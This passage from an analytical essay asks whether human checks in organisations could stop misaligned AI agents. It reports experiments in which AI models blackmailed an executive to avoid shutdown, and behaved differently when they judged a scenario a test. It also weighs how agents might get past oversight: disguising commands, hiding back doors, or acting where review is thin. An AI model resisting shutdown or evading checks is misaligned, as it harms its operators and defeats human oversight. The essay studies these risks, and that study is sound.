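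The promise is also worth less in this case because an agent that keeps running keeps its ability to attack. *q* may therefore be nearly as high as *p*, and the agent can return with another demand. The delay helps whichever side prepares faster, and the company can cheat too, by agreeing to the two weeks and using them to copy its data somewhere the agent can't reach.

The parts maker can promise to leave the agent running, but the developer can still withdraw the model and the cloud company can still switch off the server. That is presumably why Karnofsky has his AIs threaten political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs, whose agreement, he writes on Cold Takes, would "open up further strategies". A court can usually set aside a contract signed under threat, but it can't undo two weeks of running time that the agent has already had.

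### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would make this kind of demand without being told to. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

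Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and most of them sometimes resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The tests showed that models could recognise leverage and use it without instruction. The percentages can't be used to predict how often an office agent would blackmail anybody, because the researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to avoid replacement. They knew of no case of such blackmail in real use.

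Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward never blackmail anyone in this test. That is less reassuring if the newer models don't believe the scenario is real, and they may well recognise it, since it is now famous. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

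Companies can use institutional friction, borrowed from the management of human employees, instead of relying on the model's good behaviour. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, ran the same scenario on ten models but gave them a complaint channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from about 39% of runs to about 1%. The channel worked well on models disposed to seek a review, but a misaligned agent that expected to lose the review would have less reason to use it.

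The experiments also point to a weakness that is missing from the formula because it treats the victim as one company. The executive would suffer if his affair came out, but he loses little by leaving the agent running, because his employer carries that risk. He may therefore give in to a threat that the company would refuse. The parts maker could guard against this by letting any of several managers shut the agent down without the others' consent. The agent would then have to threaten all of them, and each new threat would increase the chance that somebody reports it.

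### How long large organisations take to recover

| Attack | Estimated cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | About ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its main systems |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion to its parent company that year | About two months for most systems, nine for its main claims service |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion to the British economy | Five weeks to restart production, about ten to return to normal |

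NotPetya was the closest of these to pure disruption. Russian military hackers spread it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it reached companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying couldn't restore the files. Breached.Company repeats the usual estimate of $10 billion in damage. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The only surviving copy of a directory that its network depended on was in its Ghana office, which a power cut had happened to take offline before the attack.

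Change Healthcare passes medical bills between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled nearly 40% of all claims, according to Government Technology. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2025), hackers got in on 12 February 2024 with a stolen password, through a portal that didn't require a second form of identification, and the company noticed nine days later. 94% of hospitals surveyed by their trade association reported a financial impact.

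Andrew Witty, chief executive of Change Healthcare's parent company UnitedHealth, decided to pay the hackers $22 million. IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment* says that threats to publish the data continued afterwards. Paying didn't bring a quick recovery either. Most systems were back by late April, according to *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) from AAFP, the family doctors' association. But the claims clearinghouse returned only in November, when the company was still restoring other services, according to KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024). APTA (2024), the physical therapists' association, relays an Axios report that attacks on healthcare increased after the payment and that the $22 million may have emboldened the attackers.

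Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) turned off its own systems after a cyber attack, as a precaution, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). An attacker may therefore not have to break everything it wants to stop if it can make the victim distrust its own computers. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that British production halted for five weeks from 1 September. JLR (2025) says manufacturing restarted in phases from 8 October and was back to normal by 14 November.

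The £1.9 billion comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates such events much as meteorologists rate hurricanes. It estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations, Alexander Martin reports in *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group*. JLR's accounts show £196 million of direct costs in the quarter, which excludes lost sales. Its revenue for the year fell by 20.9%, which JLR (2026) blames on American tariffs, trouble in the Chinese market and the end of old Jaguar models as well as the attack.

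None of these organisations failed, and outside money is a large part of the reason. UnitedHealth lent $9.03 billion to healthcare providers in 2024 and had been repaid about half, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. JLR arranged £3.5 billion of extra borrowing, of which the British government guaranteed £1.5 billion, and offered its suppliers £500 million in early payments. Institutions can protect a victim's operations as well as its ownership of assets by keeping it solvent while it rebuilds, although in these cases they did so for one large victim at a time.

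### When many organisations fail at once

Suppose 1,000 companies lose their systems on the same day, and 50 specialist teams can each restore one company in ten days. The teams restore 50 companies every ten days, so restoring all 1,000 takes 200 days. If every company has enough cash for 60 days, only 300 are working again before the other 700 run out of cash.

A company might survive any one of the 1,000 attacks if it happened on its own. The harm comes from so many companies waiting for the same recovery teams. Doubling the number of teams would cut the recovery time from 200 days to 100, and so would enabling half the companies to recover without help. Some companies, such as telephone operators, also need to be restored first because that may speed up everyone else's recovery.

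The outage of 19 July 2024 is the best real example of many organisations failing at once. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a crashed machine couldn't download the fix, so in most cases somebody had to restart it by hand and delete a file. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems within hours. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

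Recovery was still quick, with 97% of the affected computers back online within a week, according to CrowdStrike. The company published a simple fix the same day, and ordinary staff could apply it without waiting for specialists. No data was lost. A misaligned agent that wanted lasting damage would destroy the backups first and wouldn't publish a fix, so a deliberate attack would probably last longer than this outage did. The outage is good evidence, though, of how widely one supplier's mistake can spread.

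Organisations can fail together because they share technology, as CrowdStrike's customers did. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) explains that insurers find it hard to spread this risk because companies of every size and industry use much the same software. Organisations can also fail together because they depend on one another. JLR's suppliers had working computers but nobody to buy their parts. If the same AI model runs in 1,000 companies, it could cause both kinds of failure, since some of those companies will supply the rest. Hindustan Times reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that losses of control like those of 2026 "could easily occur in financial markets", where one firm's losses become another's within minutes.

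AI agents could shorten the queue for repairs. If they helped each team finish in five days, 50 teams would need 100 days for the 1,000 companies. But if the affected companies suspected a particular model, they would probably not let it rebuild their systems, and the teams might be slower without it than before they came to rely on it. Honest agents can also get repairs wrong. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent may make one bad decision and then worsen the problem with each step that follows.

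Money would also run short. If 20 companies each needed to borrow £3.5 billion, as JLR did, they would need £70 billion in the same few weeks, and the banks lending it might also be waiting for a recovery team.

### Why damage alone doesn't amount to rule

Skeptics can accept all of this and still deny that it leads to takeover. An AI that wiped 1,000 companies' systems would show that it is dangerous without gaining control of anything more. That would probably end the debate about whether to restrict it. The companies, their banks and rival governments would share an interest in shutting it down, and the AI would have used up the access that made it a threat. It may also have damaged the power stations and data centres it runs on.

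The history of these attacks mostly supports the skeptics. NotPetya did enormous damage but didn't give Russia control of Ukraine or Maersk. LockBit collected ransoms for years before police from several countries took over its servers. Karnofsky himself calls civilisation "pretty robust" on Cold Takes when explaining why so few things could bring it down.

The reply depends on people knowing whom to unite against. For the first hours, a deliberate attack through a software update would look just like CrowdStrike's mistake, and a careful AI might keep it looking that way. Opponents also don't always eliminate the threat. The Record reports that police operations in 2025 broke up the large ransomware gangs into many small ones, while attacks continued to grow. Misaligned copies already running outside their developer's control might survive a crackdown in the same way.

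Even so, for disruption to turn into takeover, the AIs would need, among other things, to keep running through the crisis on servers that people couldn't find, couldn't reach or didn't dare to switch off. They would therefore still need the premises, power and helpers that disruption seemed to make unnecessary. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have a headquarters that goes on producing. People elsewhere shut down the AIs they catch misbehaving and then struggle to get any use out of their own servers and robots, so disruption helps the AIs by weakening everyone else relative to them.

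The AIs would also need lasting obedience, which is hard to get through threats. They would have to renew a threat with each demand, it would lose its force once they carried it out, and every government able to strike back would have to fear it. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 90% chance of giving in, and they decided independently, all nine would give in only about 39% of the time. One refusal might be enough to stop the AIs, provided that state could find the servers. In practice, the states would influence each other. A government that had watched three others give in might see little point in holding out, or might conclude that it had to act before the rest did.

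The AIs would gain more from people depending on them than from people fearing them. Suppose that after the wipe at the parts maker, only the agent can rebuild the schedules, because the planners who used to write them left years ago. The managers may keep it running without being threatened, and give it wider access so it can work faster. If the same thing happened at power companies, banks and armies, people could remove the AIs only by accepting another stoppage like the one they had just been through.

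## Whether organisations will keep human checks

A third view of institutional friction accepts that checks work today but expects organisations to remove many of them, because checks take up staff time and companies buy agents largely to save it. The planners at the parts maker, for example, left because an agent could do their work. Similarly, if a company removes the approval step in accounts payable, a misaligned agent may not need to get past an approver there.

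### The pressure to cut verification

Lee set out to answer the best-known version of this argument, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. They warn that AI systems won't have to scheme for power that people give them. As agents become faster and cheaper than staff, companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy them widely and cut back on expensive human verification, or lose to rivals that do. The paper doesn't estimate how strong this pressure is. It calls for governments to be able to restrict AI's autonomy in important roles, which would bind all competitors at once.

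As AI agents become more accurate, a company could have less financial reason to keep human checks. Suppose a clerk who earns £30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each invoice an agent processes, so each check costs £5. If the agent gets one invoice in 100 wrong, each mistake costs £1,000 and the clerk catches half of them, a check saves £5 on average (0.01 × 0.5 × £1,000). If a better agent gets only one invoice in 1,000 wrong, the saving falls to 50p. The check still costs £5, so a manager would have good reason to drop it.

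A patient misaligned agent could get the check removed just by working carefully. The company also counts only its own losses when it decides whether to keep the check. If dropping the check makes a takeover slightly more likely, nearly all of the added risk falls on people outside the company.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to whole societies and don't assume that any AI seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems need human work. If AI does the work, the systems no longer need people's labour, and votes and purchases have less influence. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want.

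Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to those that hand control to AI. People and employers then stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the next replacement easier. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, so politics may not correct the trend. People could end up richer than today but with little say in what the economy produces or, in a worse outcome, unable to afford the land and energy that AI uses more profitably.

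Institutional friction protects against people and machines that exceed their authority, so it would not stop AI agents from using authority that organisations had given them. Banks could still recall stolen payments and courts could still enforce contracts, but nobody would have stolen anything or broken a contract.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing people in almost every kind of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, says they assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will continue without interruption. If agents still needed people for the hardest tenth of most jobs, those people would keep some bargaining power.

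### Lee's reply

Lee argues in Understanding AI that many organisations could already be much more productive with less oversight but choose to keep it, as software engineers at big banks and healthcare providers will readily say. The people who approve important decisions there can face financial, professional and legal consequences for a bad one, but they don't get fired for holding too many meetings. In industries such as finance, medicine and aviation, Lee thinks the benefit of working faster is small compared with the harm a serious mistake would do to the company. He expects agents to lead some organisations to take more risks, but doesn't find it plausible that competition will make them abandon human review altogether.

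The invoice calculation supports Lee when mistakes are expensive. If each mistake costs £100,000 instead of £1,000, a check on the better agent saves £50 on average, well above its £5 cost. But Lee also says that a video game startup might skip formal code review where a hospital system would spend months on it. A misaligned agent that runs in both could choose to act at the startup.

His reply is also consistent with a company keeping human review while people examine much less than before. Lee expects agents to free programmers from routine coding, giving them more time for reviews. One company's records can be used to test this.

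### One company's code reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year.

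| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's output of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. Lee was partly right, since people did more reviewing in total, but the amount of code grew much faster than the amount of reviewing.

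The loss of reviews doesn't seem to have harmed the company. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Many of the lost reviews may have contributed little. But developers only undo changes when they notice a fault, so this measure wouldn't detect a back door that an agent had hidden well.

He and colleagues studied one enthusiastic company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, which can't show what a bank would do. They regard their results as an upper bound, not an industry average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of public AI research projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the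 analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce the workload of the remaining human reviewers. A developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for code reviews removes the difficulty of keeping up with them.

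### Approvers who almost never refuse

A company can keep an approval step long after the approver has stopped refusing anything. The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve potentially harmful actions.

In its February study, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By the 750th session, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often as new ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

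That may be a sensible way to supervise an honest agent, but users' reasons for interrupting suggest it may work less well with a dishonest one. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons may not catch a dishonest agent that works quickly and appears to be on track.

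Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of whole plans. Most of the individual requests were probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

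Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. By this measure, replacing the human approver with software made the agent safer. However, Anthropic ran the test and sells the product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas a misaligned agent could disguise its commands and might share blind spots with the checker.

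Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the checker in March as an optional preview, and by mid-August it was the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large companies still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The 39% rejection rate for plans supports Lee's preference for reviewing proposals instead of single steps. People can judge a plan against what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little to them. An accounts payable approver likewise needs something to check a payment against, such as a delivery record that the agent can't edit. The approver also needs enough time to read it and a manager who won't complain about delays. And the company must be able to manage without the agent for a while, or nobody will dare to refuse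 it anything important.

Companies can test whether an approver would refuse a bad request. For example, a finance department could slip 40 false invoices a year in among the real ones. The check is worth keeping if the approver rejects 30 of them, but if the approver rejects only two, the company is paying for a human check that provides almost no protection.

### What finance chiefs say they would allow

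Finance departments have been more cautious than programmers, at least in their survey answers. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports that no finance chief surveyed by its research arm in September 2025 was ready to give agents full access to company data and permission to carry out transactions. Only 8.3% would allow even moderate autonomy. Some of these samples are small. PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), for example, describes a phone survey of 60.

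A larger survey of 1,434 respondents by the consulting firm Deloitte found more willingness to delegate. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* reports that 77% of finance leaders were comfortable with agents moving towards autonomous decisions, but only 14% wanted full autonomy for more critical decisions. Deloitte advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

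Two software vendors paid for surveys that show the pressure on these departments. Avalara, which sells tax software, commissioned a poll of more than 1,500 finance leaders. *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance* (Arora, 2026) reports that 92% felt their careers depended partly on proving that agents pay off. Only 7% said governance came first, and 30% hadn't updated their financial controls in the past year to cover actions by AI.

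Datarails, which sells financial planning software, surveyed 270 finance leaders in July 2026. According to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*, their teams spent 26% of the working week checking AI output, and only 5% of the leaders would send an AI-written financial report to the board without human review. The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports that 76% felt high or very high pressure to implement AI fully. Datarails benefits if finance chiefs worry about AI they can't check. Still, the results fit both sides of the argument, because the departments are keeping their checks but spend enough time on them that somebody will want to cut them.

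These statements also describe what people would do, whereas He and colleagues measured actual behaviour. Some finance departments have already replaced some human checks with AI. EY's *How CFOs plan to leverage AI for growth and productivity* quotes an unnamed executive whose colleagues objected that two people no longer checked the work. The executive said it had helped to convince them that AI was "a better control than a human".

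The law largely lets companies decide whether to keep human checks. US law requires managers of listed companies to assess their financial controls every year, and auditors of the larger companies to give an opinion on them. But it doesn't require a person to approve each payment, so a company can have software do this if the control still works. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't class software that pays invoices as high-risk.

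Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic's 97% figure supports that advice, although the company would also benefit commercially from the absence of such a rule. A rule requiring companies to test their approvers with false invoices would be harder to satisfy by approving actions without checking them.

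### Who can remove each check

| Check | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Approval of an agent's single actions | Often the user, by changing a setting |
| Second approver for payments, or the block on new vendors | The company, where its software allows it |
| Internal audit | Usually the company's board |
| Phone call before a large wire | The company, if it declines the bank's offer |
| External audit of a listed company | Lawmakers and regulators |
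| Screening of payments and new accounts | The bank, within the limits its regulator sets |
| A supplier's complaint about an unpaid invoice | The supplier, by leaving its own accounts to an agent |
| Court orders | Lawmakers and the courts |

The competitive argument applies most to the checks in the first four rows, because the company that pays for them can also drop them. Any one company's cost-cutting is less likely to remove the others, and payment companies are adding new ones. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025) describes a digital passport from the identity company Trulioo that shows who built an agent, whom it represents and what it may do.

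But banks and suppliers also face costs and competition. Instant payments are popular because they are fast, and that speed already leaves little time to reverse them. Lee's reply is most convincing when whoever controls a check also pays for the mistakes it would have caught. A bank that follows the agreed security procedure often doesn't pay for those mistakes, so it has less reason to keep an expensive reviewer.

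Each party may also drop its own check because it believes the other still has one. Suppose the company's approver and the bank's reviewer each independently miss 10% of false invoices, so 1% get past both. If the company drops its approver, 10% get through, which it may consider acceptable given what it saves. The bank can make the same calculation about its reviewer. If both drop their checks without telling each other, every false invoice gets through.
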